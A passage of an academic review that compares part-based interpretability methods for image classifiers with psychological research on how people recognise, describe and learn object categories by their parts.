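# Explaining object categories by their parts: compositional, concept-based explanations and human reasoning

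## What does it mean to explain a category by its parts?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "cat" or "clay-coloured sparrow". Most current classifiers are neural networks, and people can't tell why a picture received its label by reading the millions of learned numbers inside one. Interpretability research tries to explain these decisions. Some methods highlight the pixels that most influenced the decision. Concept-based explanations use larger units that people can name or recognise, such as a colour, a texture or a part of the object. A part-based explanation uses parts as its units, as in "the picture shows a bird because of this beak and these wings".

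Researchers who build part-based methods often say that people explain in the same way. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a network that compares regions of a new picture with stored patches of training pictures. They wanted its interpretability to agree "with the way humans describe their own thinking" when they classify. Their example is a person who says that a bird looks like a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and wing bars look like those of a typical one. The method in *COMiX* (Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues, 2025) also traces regions of a picture back to training images, and the paper states that humans often explain a decision by breaking the image into concepts and pointing to matching regions in familiar images. *Interpretable Object Recognition by Semantic Prototype Analysis*, by Wan, Wang and Chen, includes a drawing of an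 imagined person who is asked why an animal is a cat. The person points at the picture, names its pointed ears, curly whiskers, fluffy paws and bushy tail, and adds that these usually appear on a cat.

The claim is intuitive, and the cat speaker is believable, but the papers offer little evidence for it. None of the 57 references in Chen and colleagues' paper is a study of how people categorise; the closest is an article on case-based reasoning in medicine, cited to support a remark about radiologists. Sivaprasad and colleagues cite a 1974 model of semantic memory and Gregory Murphy's *The Big Book of Concepts*, which are more about what people know of categories than how they justify a judgement. Wan and colleagues rely on *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), which showed mock-up explanations to users of Merlin, a phone app for identifying birds, and collected their feedback. That is mainly evidence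 about the explanations people like to receive from a machine, not the explanations they would give.

### Categories, parts and concepts

*Mythological Character of Categorization Research in Psychology* (Epstein, 1982) roughly defines a category as a group of non-identical things that somebody treats as equivalent. Rosch and her collaborators (1976) describe a taxonomy as a system in which every category except the broadest lies wholly inside one broader category. *Objects, Parts, and Categories* (Tversky and Hemenway, 1984) gives the examples of furniture, table, card table and animal, bird, robin. Table and bird belong to the basic level, which people prefer when they name things. Furniture and animal are superordinate, and card table and robin are subordinate.

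A category's level affects what a part-based explanation has to include. "Cat" is a basic-level category, and ears, whiskers and paws help distinguish cats from chairs. But the usual benchmark for part-based methods is CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and nearly all of its categories are subordinate. Every species in it has a beak, two wings and a tail, so naming these parts cannot explain why a bird is one species rather than another. The explanation has to rely on what the parts look like. In an example from Wan and colleagues, their system labels a bird a parakeet auklet because its nape is black, its breast and belly are white, and its bill is shorter than its head.

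A part, in the strict sense, is a distinct segment of an object, such as a handle or a wing. Colour and size are properties, whether they belong to the whole object or to one segment. Winston, Chaffin and Herrmann (1987), in *A Taxonomy of Part-Whole Relations*, illustrate the difference with an oriole, which is a type of bird, has wings and is brightly coloured. These statements describe its category, its parts and a property. They also separate components from pieces. Sawing up a typewriter produces pieces with arbitrary boundaries and no particular job in the machine, whereas a component has a function and a place. The distinction matters for machine explanations because a square patch of a photograph may coincide with a wing, or may just as well be a piece that is half wing and half sky.

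A relation is how parts stand to one another, such as "above" or "attached to the side of". The comparison of the auklet's bill with its head is also a relation. An object's configuration is the overall arrangement of its parts, which gives rise to its shape, as Murphy (1991) observes.

"Concept" varies in meaning more than the other terms. Psychologists generally use it for a person's mental representation of a category. In interpretability, a concept is a property that people can name or recognise and that researchers have linked to a model's internal activity, though definitions vary within the field. Wan and colleagues define concepts as semantic "building blocks" that do not belong to any one category, while Sivaprasad and colleagues define a concept as an individual feature that the classifier has learned. Sivaprasad and colleagues also cite Murphy's book for the view that concepts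 divide into smaller constituents, but Murphy is referring to something in a person's mind, and they are referring to something in a network. From here on, "concept" has its interpretability meaning.

### A cup and a bucket

*Recognition-by-Components* (Biederman, 1987), a theory of how people recognise objects from simple volumes, gives the example of a cup and a bucket with the same cylindrical body and the same curved handle. The handle is at the side of the cup but arches over the top of the bucket. Real cups and buckets also differ in size and material, but the example holds those fixed to isolate the handle's position. Both objects have a body and a handle, so having those parts cannot fully explain why one of them is a cup.

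A compositional explanation combines several concepts by a stated rule, and a bare list has no rule. The simplest rule is a sum. ProtoPNet multiplies each similarity score by a weight and adds up the results. *DisParQ* (2026), a recent method, likewise yields a short list of recognisable parts with a weight for each. Now apply a sum to the cup and the bucket. Let $b(x)$ be the evidence for a cylindrical body in picture $x$ and $h(x)$ the evidence for a handle, wherever in the picture it is. The score for "cup" is

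$$S_{\text{cup}}(x) = w_1\,b(x) + w_2\,h(x)$$

and the score for "bucket" has the same form with other weights. If both pictures show the body and the handle equally clearly, $b$ and $h$ take the same values for each. Both pictures then get the same "cup" score and the same "bucket" score, and the classifier must give them the same label. No choice of weights helps. Nor does a logical formula such as "body and handle", which is true of both.

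A cup and a bucket can both be described as a body with a handle, so a description that distinguishes them must also say how the parts are related. "There is a body, there is a handle, and the handle is attached to the side of the body" fits the cup but not the bucket. Biederman calls this kind of representation a structural description. The relations it can include are the components' relative sizes, their orientation and where they join. He compares this to speech, where "fur" and "rough" contain the same sounds in a different order. The idea is far older than cognitive science. In a Buddhist dialogue retold in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the monk Nagasena tells a king that a chariot is its wheels, yoke and chassis assembled and working together, not any one of those parts alone or all of them laid out flat. Winston and colleagues say much the same about components in general.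 A cup's handle, for example, can work as a handle in only a few positions.

Some machine methods use richer rules than a sum. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) describes decision trees built on prototypes, hierarchical graphs of object parts, and scene graphs. In a graph, the line between two parts can have a label such as "attached to the side of". A tree can represent which parts must be present or absent together, but not where they are unless one of its tests is about position.

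However, a network might tell cups from buckets and still display the same two parts for each. The numbers that represent the handle region could also carry information about the rest of the object, including where the handle sits on it. Aniraj (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, reports that in modern vision transformers, a widely used type of image network, each part's representation does encode information from the whole object. This is called leakage, meaning that information reaches the decision through a named part but comes from elsewhere. In the cup case, the displayed explanation would leave out the information that the network used to tell the two objects apart.

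### Three claims in one sentence

"People explain categories by their parts" can mean any of three things. The recognition claim is that people recognise objects by their parts. For example, the visual system finds the handle and body of a cup and identifies the cup from them. The representation claim is that parts make up much of what people know about a category and of what they say when they describe it. The reasons claim is that people cite parts as reasons when someone asks them to justify a judgement. The cat speaker illustrates this third claim.

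Any of these can hold without the others. Someone who sees a cat cross a garden at dusk may recognise it by its outline and walk but, when asked how they knew, mention whiskers they could not have seen. The whiskers are then part of the reason they give, although they played no role in recognition. Similarly, people know that birds have hearts but do not recognise birds by them. Murphy points out that people asked to list a category's features generally leave out such internal parts. Even a description therefore includes only some of what they know. Conversely, the visual system could use parts too quickly for the person to report them. Biederman's theory is about how a picture is first matched to memory, so it could still be right even if people were very bad at giving reasons.

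Each claim needs different evidence. Experimenters can test the recognition claim by deleting or rearranging parts and measuring speed and errors, and the representation claim by collecting descriptions. Testing the reasons claim requires asking people why they put an object in a category and recording their answers.

The machine-learning papers do not keep the three separate. In Sivaprasad and colleagues' paper, the abstract is about how humans explain decisions, the caption of the opening illustration is about how they make sense of new objects, and the introduction is about how concepts divide into constituents. Chen and colleagues mostly keep to how people describe their thinking, but they also ask whether a machine can "imitate this way of thinking", which assumes that the description is accurate. *Explain Before You Answer* (Ke, Hsu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of systems that answer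 questions about pictures step by step, makes the broader claim that humans naturally break complex scenes into objects, attributes and relationships. That claim is about reasoning in general, so it gives little support to any particular view of why someone calls an animal a cat.

The reasons claim also depends on what the explanation is for. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists several purposes of human explanation, among them teaching, checking another person's understanding, assigning blame and persuading. Chen and colleagues' example of ornithologists and physicians explaining to others how to solve a hard case is an example of teaching. A good teacher names the wing bars because a beginner can look for them, even if the teacher no longer needs them to identify the bird.

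### Convincing people and being true of the model

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes between the plausibility and the faithfulness of an explanation. The paper is about language systems, but the distinction also applies to images. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. In research on explaining object categories, it also covers how closely the explanation resembles one that people would give. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what produced the model's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg stress that an explanation can have either without the other.

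People may accept an explanation that is false of the classifier and reject one that is true of it. In an invented example, a company trains a classifier to separate cups from buckets, using pictures in which every cup stands on a table and every bucket stands on grass. The classifier's output comes to depend only on whether the bottom of the picture is green. Given a new photograph of a bucket on a lawn, it correctly labels the object a bucket. One explanation is that the object is a bucket because this handle arches over the top of this deep body. Most people would accept that, and it includes the relation that a list of parts lacks, but it is false of the classifier, which would label the same bucket a cup if it were photographed on a table. A second explanation is that the object is a bucket because the lower edge of the picture is green. People would find this absurd as a reason for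 calling something a bucket, but it correctly describes how the classifier chose the label.

The handle explanation is also correct about the bucket, which is easy to mistake for faithfulness. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition that separates the two, since good arguments for an answer exist regardless of how a model reached it. An explanation of a wrong answer can also be entirely faithful.

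Asking people which explanation they prefer therefore cannot measure faithfulness. Wan and colleagues asked 15 participants to choose the most convincing of three systems' explanations for bird photographs. When their own system attached verbal labels to its prototypes, it received 43% of the choices, against 37% for ProtoPNet; without the labels, it received 33% and ProtoPNet 36%. Wrong labels reduced participants' trust in the system, and some of its labels do sit on the wrong part of the bird. These results are useful evidence about plausibility, but the system computes its answer from similarities between image regions and prototypes, and a separate matching step supplies the words. A participant can see whether "black nape" fits the bird, but not whether the nape determined the system's answer. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for this reason that tests of faithfulness should not involve human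 judgement.

Designers of prototype networks reply that their explanations are faithful by construction. *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of such networks, lists three reasons people call ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: the final layer is a simple linear model, the decision rests solely on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first two describe the architecture, and anyone can check them by reading the code. The third concerns what the network has learned, and leakage can make it false. The explanation can show the network's actual arithmetic even when the number labelled "head" measures something other than the head. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating inherent interpretability as a claim until someone has verified it. They also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since any explanation simplifies, so they prefer to ask how faithful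 a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

An explanation's resemblance to human explanations can be a reason to doubt it. If a classifier relies on green edges, or on a statistical texture that no person would notice, a faithful explanation of it will look strange, and a familiar list of ears and whiskers should raise suspicion. People's explanations can be unfaithful too. Someone who recognizes a cat by its walk but then mentions its whiskers has given a plausible explanation that doesn't describe how they recognized it, and a machine that closely copied human explanations would copy this fault as well.

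## Do people recognise objects by their parts?

The claim that people recognise objects by their parts concerns how viewers first match what they see to memory, before they say anything about it. Its best-known version is recognition-by-components, the theory that the cup and bucket example came from. Biederman limited the theory to what he called primal access, the first match between memory and a single object that the viewer had no reason to expect. He excluded sand and water because he thought people identify them by colour and texture. He also excluded cases like finding a shirt in a laundry pile from a visible bit of its fabric, which he regarded as an inference from a few known possibilities.

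### From edges to a match in memory

In Biederman's account, the visual system first extracts edges, the places where brightness, texture or colour changes, producing something like a line drawing. It then registers whether those edges are straight, curved, symmetrical or parallel, and whether they end at a common point. Biederman calls these properties nonaccidental, because only an unlikely alignment of eye and object could produce them by chance. For example, the curved rim of a plate looks straight only from exactly edge-on. The viewer can also detect these properties without measuring how long or how curved an object is. People typically take longer to make those measurements than to identify the object, so Biederman argued that recognition can't depend on them.

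The next problem is how to tell where one part ends and another begins. Hoffman and Richards (1984), in *Parts of recognition*, used geometry to answer it. When two solid shapes penetrate each other, their surfaces almost always meet in an inward crease, as where a candle stands in a cake. An inward crease is therefore a good guess for a boundary between parts, even when the parts were never separate, as with a nose and a face.

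Many objects have no creases, so Hoffman and Richards generalised the idea. At any point, a surface bends most in one direction and least in another, at right angles to the first. The amounts of bending in these two directions are the principal curvatures, with inward bends counted as negative. A line of curvature is a path that keeps following one of the two directions. The minima rule puts part boundaries wherever a principal curvature reaches a negative minimum along its line of curvature, which is roughly where the surface dips inward most sharply.

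The Schröder staircase, a line drawing of steps that seems to flip between two positions in depth, lets anyone test this. When the drawing flips, two dots that lay on one step lie on two neighbouring steps. The flip turns inward creases into outward ones, so the boundaries between steps have to move. The rule does not always determine where to divide an object, though. An elbow-shaped block has a single inward crease, and people see three plausible ways of cutting it. Singh, Seyranian and Hoffman therefore added a short-cut rule, that other things being equal people prefer the shortest cut, and supported it with five experiments.

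In Biederman's theory, once the object is in pieces, the visual system matches each piece to one of a small set of simple volumes called geons. A geon is the volume that a cross-section sweeps out as it moves along an axis. For example, a circle moving along a straight line makes a cylinder. The cross-section can have straight or curved edges (2 options) and one of three degrees of symmetry (3). As it moves, it can stay the same size, expand, or expand and then contract (3). The axis can be straight or curved (2). That gives $2 \times 3 \times 3 \times 2 = 36$ geons.

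Hoffman and Richards rejected any list of cylinders, cones and spheres as ad hoc and too narrow for the shapes of real objects, so their rule fixes the boundaries of parts and leaves the shapes open. The disagreement matters because someone can accept that people recognise objects by parts and still reject geons. Biederman conceded that none of his experiments tested the particular set of 36, or even whether the number of components has a limit. *Human Image Understanding* (Biederman, 1992), a report to the US Air Force office that funded the work, gives a lower number, 24.

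The last ingredient is relations. For a pair of geons Biederman lists their relative size (3 values), whether one is above, below or beside the other (3 values, which he counts as 2.4 because only about 80% of objects have a fixed top and bottom), and three two-valued facts about how and where they join. These multiply to 57.6 combinations, so the number of possible two-geon objects is

$$36 \times 36 \times 57.6 \approx 74{,}650$$

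A third geon raises this to about 154 million. By a generous estimate, people can tell apart 30,000 kinds of object, so nearly all the possible combinations go unused. If real objects are spread evenly among them, two or three geons and their relations will almost always be enough to identify one object. That assumption is questionable, because dogs, cows and horses all have a barrel-shaped body on four legs, with a neck and head at one end. Biederman supported it only informally, by altering one geon or relation in an object and finding that he rarely got another recognisable object.

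Finally, the visual system simultaneously compares the arrangement of geons with arrangements in memory. Partial matches count, and the strength of a match depends on how many components the picture and the memory share. This is how the theory explains why people can recognise a chair with a missing leg.

### Drawings with parts or lines missing

Biederman, Ju and Clapper tested partial matches with line drawings of 36 common objects. A lamp needed two components to look complete and an elephant needed nine. The researchers removed components, always leaving at least two, and showed each drawing for 100 milliseconds before covering it with random lines. Forty-eight people named the objects aloud. They named six- and nine-component objects correctly almost 90% of the time when only three or four components were present, and they answered faster when more were present. Complete drawings of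 complex objects took no longer to name than drawings of simple ones, which counts against any theory in which the viewer traces the outline bit by bit.

The experimenters kept the largest components and sometimes a small but telling one, such as an animal's eye. An aeroplane reduced to a fuselage and two wings has lost six of its nine components but keeps much of its outline. So people don't need all the parts to recognise an object, but the result doesn't show whether they match the remaining parts one by one or match the rough shape those parts make together.

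A second experiment tests the theory more directly, because it removed lines without changing which parts were shown. Biederman and Blickle deleted the same amount of contour from each drawing in two ways. In the recoverable version, the gaps fell in the middle of lines, where a viewer can fill in a straight or smoothly curved edge. In the unrecoverable version, the gaps were placed at the inward corners so that the remaining lines would seem to join, merging the parts. For example, the handle of a cup seemed to continue the curve of its rim.

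People named most recoverable drawings correctly when they had enough time, but got 65% wrong at 100 milliseconds. The median error rate for unrecoverable drawings was 100%, and looking for five seconds hardly helped. Even participants who had seen the intact pictures beforehand failed to name more than 60% of the unrecoverable drawings.

The unrecoverable drawings not only hide the true parts but also suggest false ones and destroy corners, which a theory without parts could also treat as important. Biederman and Blickle therefore ran a further test with 18 objects in which they deleted either corners or the middles of lines, without creating any false joins. At the hardest setting, with 65% of the contour deleted and 100 milliseconds to look, the error rate was 54% when corners were missing and 31% when the middles of lines were missing. At 750 milliseconds it was below 10% for both. Missing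 corners alone therefore can't explain why five seconds was not enough for the unrecoverable drawings. People seem to fail because they group the lines into the wrong parts, which is good evidence that some grouping comes before recognition.

The same programme compared line drawings with colour photographs. People named the photographs 11 milliseconds faster but made 3.9% more errors, and colour did not especially help with objects that have a typical colour, such as bananas. So colour and texture add little to the first match for everyday objects with clear edges.

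### Shared parts and shared lines

Biederman's 1992 report describes a stricter test by Biederman and Cooper (1991). It relied on priming, the gain in speed and accuracy when people name something a second time. Biederman and Cooper divided each drawing into two complementary halves that shared no lines. For some drawings, each half contained every other edge and corner of every part. For others, each half contained half of the parts in full.

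People named a half-picture of an object and, several minutes later, named a second half-picture. The second showed the same half, the complementary half, or a different object with the same name, such as a grand piano after an upright piano. The different object was the control, since any benefit from having named the first picture must then come from the shared word or idea rather than the shape.

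When the two halves showed the same parts through different lines, the complement gained as much as the identical picture. When they showed different parts, the complement gained no more than a picture of a different piano, even though it was the other half of the same piano. Of the three explanations, only memory for parts fits both results, because memory for the particular lines would predict a smaller gain in the first case and memory for the whole object would predict a larger gain in the second.

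Gerhardstein and Olsen (2020), in *Using eye-tracking to parse object recognition*, repeated the comparison on a shorter timescale and analysed data from 37 students. Each student saw a half-picture and then had to find it in an array of four: the same half, its complement, a different object of the same kind and something unrelated. When the halves had different parts, the students looked quickly and only at the right one. When the halves had the same parts, they first looked equally at both, as Biederman and Cooper would expect, but later looked more at the one they had seen.

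So the students had also kept some record of the particular lines. Gerhardstein and Olsen conclude that people hold more than one kind of representation and that the parts come first. Their task tests memory for the particular lines within moments, whereas naming an object minutes later does not require that memory. The late effect therefore weakens the claim that vision discards the lines much more than the claim that people use parts to name objects.

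### Familiar views

The main rival theory, the view-based account, holds that people remember an object as a set of two-dimensional views rather than a list of parts, and recognise a new view by its closeness to the stored ones. According to *Categorical relations in shape perception* (1996), a structural description records that one feature is above or beside another, while a view records the features' coordinates. Peissig and Tarr (2007), who reviewed two decades of the field, write that structural descriptions inspired much of the research that followed their appearance in the early 1980s, and that experiments on views challenged them in the 1990s.

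The two theories predict different results when an object is rotated in depth. If people recognise a list of parts and relations, a new angle should make recognition only slightly harder, as long as the same parts are visible. If they interpolate between stored views, they should find a new view easier when it lies between two familiar ones than when it lies far outside them. Bülthoff and Edelman (1992), in *Psychophysical support for a two-dimensional view interpolation theory of object recognition*, showed people unfamiliar computer-generated objects from certain angles, then tested whether they recognised the objects from other angles. Interpolation between views described their performance better than methods that relied on a three-dimensional model.

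In *How Are Three-Dimensional Objects Represented in the Brain?* (online 2004), Bülthoff, Edelman and Tarr discuss a range of such experiments, which tightly controlled shape, lighting and previous exposure. In all of them, recognition depended on viewpoint and was best for familiar views. Binocular depth information helped only partly. Rotating an object in depth disrupted recognition more than deforming its flat image did, which is hard to reconcile with any theory in which people recover solid volumes from the image.

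Biederman's side had several answers. Recognition-by-components predicts stable recognition only when the same distinctive geons remain visible. A tube viewed straight down its axis looks like a disc, and parts can hide behind one another, so the theory predicts that recognition will be harder from such views. Many of the objects in the view experiments were shaped like bent wire and had much the same geons as one another. Everyday objects gave different results. Biederman's 1992 report describes priming that survived changes in an object's position, size or orientation in depth, until parts disappeared from view.

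Biederman and Bar (2000) also questioned whether people's worse recognition of objects from a new viewpoint shows how they represent shape. They argue that when experimenters teach people arbitrary names for new objects, people may use viewpoint as a cue without it being part of how they represent shape. Similarly, if tables always appeared on the left of a screen and chairs on the right, people asked to tell them apart would soon use the side of the screen, but nobody would conclude that the mind represents chairs as things on the right.

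Tjan and Legge (1998), in *The viewpoint complexity of an object recognition task*, identified a problem with the evidence on both sides. Researchers took a small drop in recognition performance when the viewpoint changed as support for parts, and a large drop as support for views, but they had no measure of how much viewpoint should matter for a given set of objects and a given task. Biederman's drawings, made of distinct geons, produced small drops and sets of similar-looking objects produced large ones, so much of the disagreement was about stimuli. The results are consistent if people use parts when parts distinguish the objects, and something closer to remembered views when they don't.

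### Scrambled objects and overall shape

In *The Role of Parts and Spatial Relations in Object Identification*, Cave and Kosslyn (1993) separated the effect of having the right parts from the effect of having them in the right places, which the part-deletion experiments do not do. When they scrambled the positions of an object's parts, people took longer to name it and made more errors. How they divided the object into parts made no difference to speed or accuracy as long as people had a second to look, and sometimes as little as 200 milliseconds. The division mattered only under the poorest viewing conditions.

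This counts against any theory in which recognition must go through one correct set of parts. Biederman's theory could still be defended, because it is about the first match, and he estimated that the eye needs about 200 milliseconds to fill in interrupted lines. A person with that long to look could fill in the lines of a badly cut drawing and then find its natural parts. That would explain the missing effect, but it would also mean that Cave and Kosslyn's experiment can't show that natural parts are needed. The finding that scrambling harms recognition is firmer, and theories based on structural descriptions and those based on stored views both predict it.

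Some evidence suggests that people also register the overall shape of an object without going through its parts. Hollis, Humphreys and Allen (2021), in *Intermediate, wholistic shape representation in object recognition*, briefly showed one shape before another and asked whether the second was a real object. People answered faster when the two had a similar overall shape, whether or not the second appeared where the first had drawn their attention. The benefit was just as large for invented shapes as for real objects, so it didn't come from recognising what the shape was. A similar process may have helped people recognise the aeroplane with only its fuselage and wings.

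### Faces

Faces are the clearest exception. In *Parts and Wholes in Face Recognition* (1993), Tanaka and Farah had people learn faces and then tested their memory for single features, such as a nose. People chose between two versions of the feature shown alone, or between two whole faces that differed only in that feature. They were more accurate with the whole faces, even though the rest of the face was identical in both and so could not by itself indicate which to choose.

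Tanaka and Farah found that people recognised a facial feature, such as a nose, more easily in its face than alone. If people stored a face as a list of separate features, the two tasks should be about equally easy. Tanaka and Farah concluded that face recognition is holistic, which means that people represent a face largely as one unit. The advantage did not appear with scrambled faces, upside-down faces or houses. A house also has standard parts (a door, windows, a roof) in a standard arrangement, so such an arrangement is not enough to produce the effect.

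Biederman had allowed for this six years earlier. He suspected that people know they are looking at a face and not a chair before they know whose face it is, and he warned against treating results with faces as typical of perception in general. His theory is about recognising that something is a face, while Tanaka and Farah studied memory for particular faces. Both can therefore be right, though this makes Biederman's theory narrower.

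### Fragments smaller than a part

In *Atoms of Recognition in Human and Computer Vision*, Ullman and colleagues (2016) tested how little of a photograph people need to recognise the object in it. They cut small patches out of photographs of objects, made them progressively smaller or coarser, and showed the different versions to different people online. They were looking for minimal recognisable images, which are patches that most people could name even though most could not name any slightly smaller or blurrier version. The change often looked tiny, but far fewer people recognised the object after it.

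Many of these patches show only a fragment of a part or the place where two parts meet. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that recognition starts from two or three whole volumes. Biederman could have treated such a patch like the shirt in the laundry, as a case where people infer the object from scraps, without primal access. But the sudden collapse suggests that people rely on particular local details, which a theory of large, simple volumes does not account for. The result probably shows that people can name an object from its parts alone, but can also name it in other ways.

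### Where parts and relations matter

The case for part-based recognition is strongest for everyday objects that differ in a few large volumes, when people see them briefly and name them at the basic level. Singh and Hoffman (2001), in *Part-Based Representations of Visual Shape and Implications for Visual Cognition*, review several kinds of experiment and conclude that the visual system computes parts rapidly and early. The work on views, faces and fragments does not overturn this conclusion.

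Biederman's theory is much weaker for categories whose members share their parts. To estimate how many objects people know, he sampled 30 pages of a dictionary and counted the nouns for things people can readily tell apart. He kept "penguin" and "ostrich" but left out "wood thrush", because people can't easily distinguish one from a sparrow. For such cases he expected people to rely on colour, texture and small differences between components. Many of the species in CUB are similarly hard to distinguish, so his theory doesn't explain how people tell them apart, though it might explain how they know the animal is a bird.

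Scrambling can't show whether people code relations separately from parts, because moving the parts also stops the object from matching any stored view. *Independent Processing of Parts and of Their Spatial Organization in Complex Visual Objects* provides better evidence from a visual search experiment. People looked for a target among other synthetic three-dimensional objects that had the same parts as the target, the same arrangement, or both. Each kind of similarity impaired the search, and when the objects shared both, the impairment equalled the sum of the two separate impairments. If people stored parts and arrangement as a single pattern, one would expect the two kinds of similarity to interact.

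Biederman and Hummel built the separation into a computer model called JIM, which takes a line drawing and has some units for the shape of a geon and others for relations such as "above", "larger than" and "perpendicular to". Units that describe the same geon fire in synchrony, which lets the model keep track of which relation belongs to which part. The later stages of the model need the relations as well as the shapes to tell apart objects made of the same geons. The model therefore predicts that a single geon should not prime an object. Cooper and Biederman showed people the largest geon of an object just before the object itself, and seeing the geon gave them no advantage.

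Erdogan and colleagues (2016) cite other evidence that people code parts and the relations between them separately. In one experiment, people could not ignore the relations between objects in a scene even when these were irrelevant to the task. Brain-imaging studies also found that the lateral occipital complex, a region involved in recognising objects, codes both parts and relations explicitly. The case for separate coding is fairly good for objects made of distinct volumes but not for upright faces, because changing the arrangement of a face's features seems to alter how well people recognise the features themselves.

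## Do people learn and describe categories by their parts?

To find out whether parts also make up much of what people know about a category, psychologists have mostly given people the category's name and asked them to describe its members in writing.

### What people list

Rosch and her collaborators collected the best-known lists of category attributes. They used six superordinate categories, such as furniture and tools, with three basic-level categories in each and two subordinates for each of those. People had 90 seconds to list the attributes of a category, and the researchers dropped any attribute that fewer than a third of the participants mentioned. Seven judges then removed attributes that weren't true of every member and added ones that were, if someone had already listed them.

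In 1984, Tversky and Hemenway sorted these attributes into parts and non-parts. A part had to be a portion of the whole, fit a sentence such as "a saw has a blade", and count as a part for most judges who knew nothing about the study. The judges also counted materials, which are not strictly parts, so the results list "wood" as a part of a guitar. Materials made up only 9% of the parts.

Tversky and Hemenway repeated the exercise with living things, using plant and animal as superordinates and tree, flower, fish and bird as basic-level categories. The table gives the percentage of attributes that were parts.

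| Lists | Superordinate | Basic | Subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, amended by judges | 20% | 64% | 60% |
| Objects, as people listed them | 38% | 66% | 58% |
| Living things, amended by judges | 40% | 52% | 38% |
| Living things, as people listed them | 25% | 70% | 46% |

Parts make up the majority at the basic level in every row. In the amended lists, furniture has no attributes, while chair has legs, a seat, a back and arms, along with "comfortable" and "you sit on it". Kitchen chair adds no attributes to those of chair. When people described plants and animals at the basic level, 71% of the parts they mentioned came in the first half of their lists, compared with about half at the other two levels.

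People listed fewer parts for subordinate categories than for basic-level ones, although they obviously know that a pine tree has a trunk. Tversky and Hemenway's explanation is that people try to be informative and silently compare a category with others at the same level. A trunk distinguishes a tree from grass or a bush but not a pine from an oak, so for a pine people mention needles instead. The lists therefore include only some of what people know, chosen to inform an imagined listener.

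The lists also leave out how the parts fit together. Tversky and Hemenway believed that the configuration of parts was what mattered, and they attributed its absence to the task, in which participants were asked for a list. They may be right, but then their data can't show how much people know about the relations between parts. A participant could follow the instructions and write "body, handle" for both a cup and a bucket.

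### Which categories parts distinguish

Tversky and Hemenway also tested whether parts distinguish categories from one another. They counted how many of 20 kinds of furniture had each attribute. The median part belonged to one kind and the median non-part attribute to two. For 20 kinds of vehicle, the medians were three and six. Parts were also more distinctive than other attributes for clothing, weapons, animals and plants.

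Subordinate categories showed the opposite pattern, usually sharing parts more widely than non-parts. Among ten kinds of table, the median part belonged to nine and the median non-part to two. Among ten familiar birds, including the robin, the owl and the pelican, the median part belonged to all ten and the median non-part to two. Trees were an exception, with a median of three for both. When people listed parts of subordinate plants and animals, they added a modifier to about a third of them, as in "red petals", compared with a tenth at the basic level.

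These descriptions came from students, who may not know much about birds. Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, studied 12 bird experts and 12 dog experts, all with at least ten years' experience. Each group served as novices for the other's animals. The experts listed attributes for "animal", for "bird" and "dog", and for four familiar kinds of bird and four of dog. Tanaka and Taylor counted only new attributes, so "has wings" counted for "bird" but not again for "robin".

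Novices added far more new attributes at the basic level than at the subordinate level, as in earlier studies. Experts added almost as many for robins and crows, or for beagles and collies, as for birds or dogs in general. The bird experts listed about as many new parts for each kind of bird as the dog experts did (an average of 1.4 against 1.3), but more of their parts had a modifier (1.25 against 0.58), and they listed more behaviour, such as where a bird lives or how it feeds (5.1 items against 3.2). Across both groups, 78% of the parts listed at the subordinate level had a modifier, compared with 14% at the basic level.

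Expertise also affected how people named pictures. Bird experts used a name such as "robin" instead of "bird" for 74% of the bird pictures, while dog experts named the breed for only 40% of the dogs. Tanaka and Taylor suggest that birdwatchers practise identifying species, whereas dog experts mostly train or breed one or two kinds of dog. In a timed test, bird experts took 635 milliseconds to confirm that a picture showed a specific kind of bird, such as a robin, and 616 milliseconds to confirm that it showed a bird. With dogs, the bird experts took 731 milliseconds for the breed and 638 for "dog". So experts seem able to categorise something as a robin without first categorising it as a bird.

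Chen and colleagues' paper on ProtoPNet gives the example of a sparrow identified by its typical-looking head and wing bars. The example fits these results fairly well. But the experts also wrote a great deal about behaviour, much of which a photograph can't show, so a system that cites only parts describes a bird more narrowly than they did. The experts were describing a named species from memory, though, and might have relied more on parts if they had been defending their identification of a particular picture.

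### From appearance to function

Tversky and Hemenway argue that parts are important because they link how a thing looks to what it does. A handle is long, thin and about the right size for a hand, and people grasp it. A seat is a flat surface at a certain height, and people sit on it. Names like "handle" and "seat" refer to both a shape and a use, unlike "red" and "heavy". Someone who sees a handle on an unfamiliar object can therefore guess how to hold it. Tversky and Hemenway think the basic level is so useful because it is the level at which people can infer the most about function from structure.

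Tversky and Hemenway asked 15 students to rate how good the parts of everyday objects were on a seven-point scale, without telling them what "good" meant. The highest-rated part of a chair was its seat, of a saw its blade, and of a piano its keys. These parts are all easy to see and essential to the object's use. The students agreed moderately, with correlations from 0.21 for trucks to 0.66 for saws and lettuces. Tversky and Hemenway could not separate the effect of being conspicuous from that of being useful, because the two go together in most real objects. The ratings fit their explanation, but would also fit a simpler one in which people prefer large, obvious parts.

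### A basic level without parts

Objects with the same parts usually have the same shape and use, so lists of attributes can't show whether parts make a level basic or merely occur there. Murphy (1991), in *Parts in object concepts*, tested a different explanation, that a level is basic when its categories are both informative and distinctive. "Car" is informative, and cars differ clearly from other vehicles. "Vehicle" is much less informative. "Two-door sedan" is slightly more informative than "car", but two-door sedans are easy to confuse with four-door ones. On this account, parts matter because they are a good source of distinctive information, which other features could also provide.

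Murphy needed categories that had many distinctive features but few parts. He cut 16 roughly rectangular patterns out of coloured paper and arranged them into three levels of categories. Colour defined the top level, where one category contained blue and yellow patterns and the other red and green ones. Each middle-level category had its own kind of edge and its own markings, such as solid squares or wavy lines. The lowest-level categories differed in a single detail, such as whether the stripes were vertical or horizontal.

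Students listed an average of 1.0 feature for the top level, 6.75 for the middle and 7.62 for the lowest, a steep rise much like the one Rosch and her collaborators found with real objects. Four judges counted the parts and found 0.5, 1.25 and 1.875 for the same levels. The patterns gained less than one part between the top and middle levels, whereas real categories gain more than five between the superordinate and basic levels.

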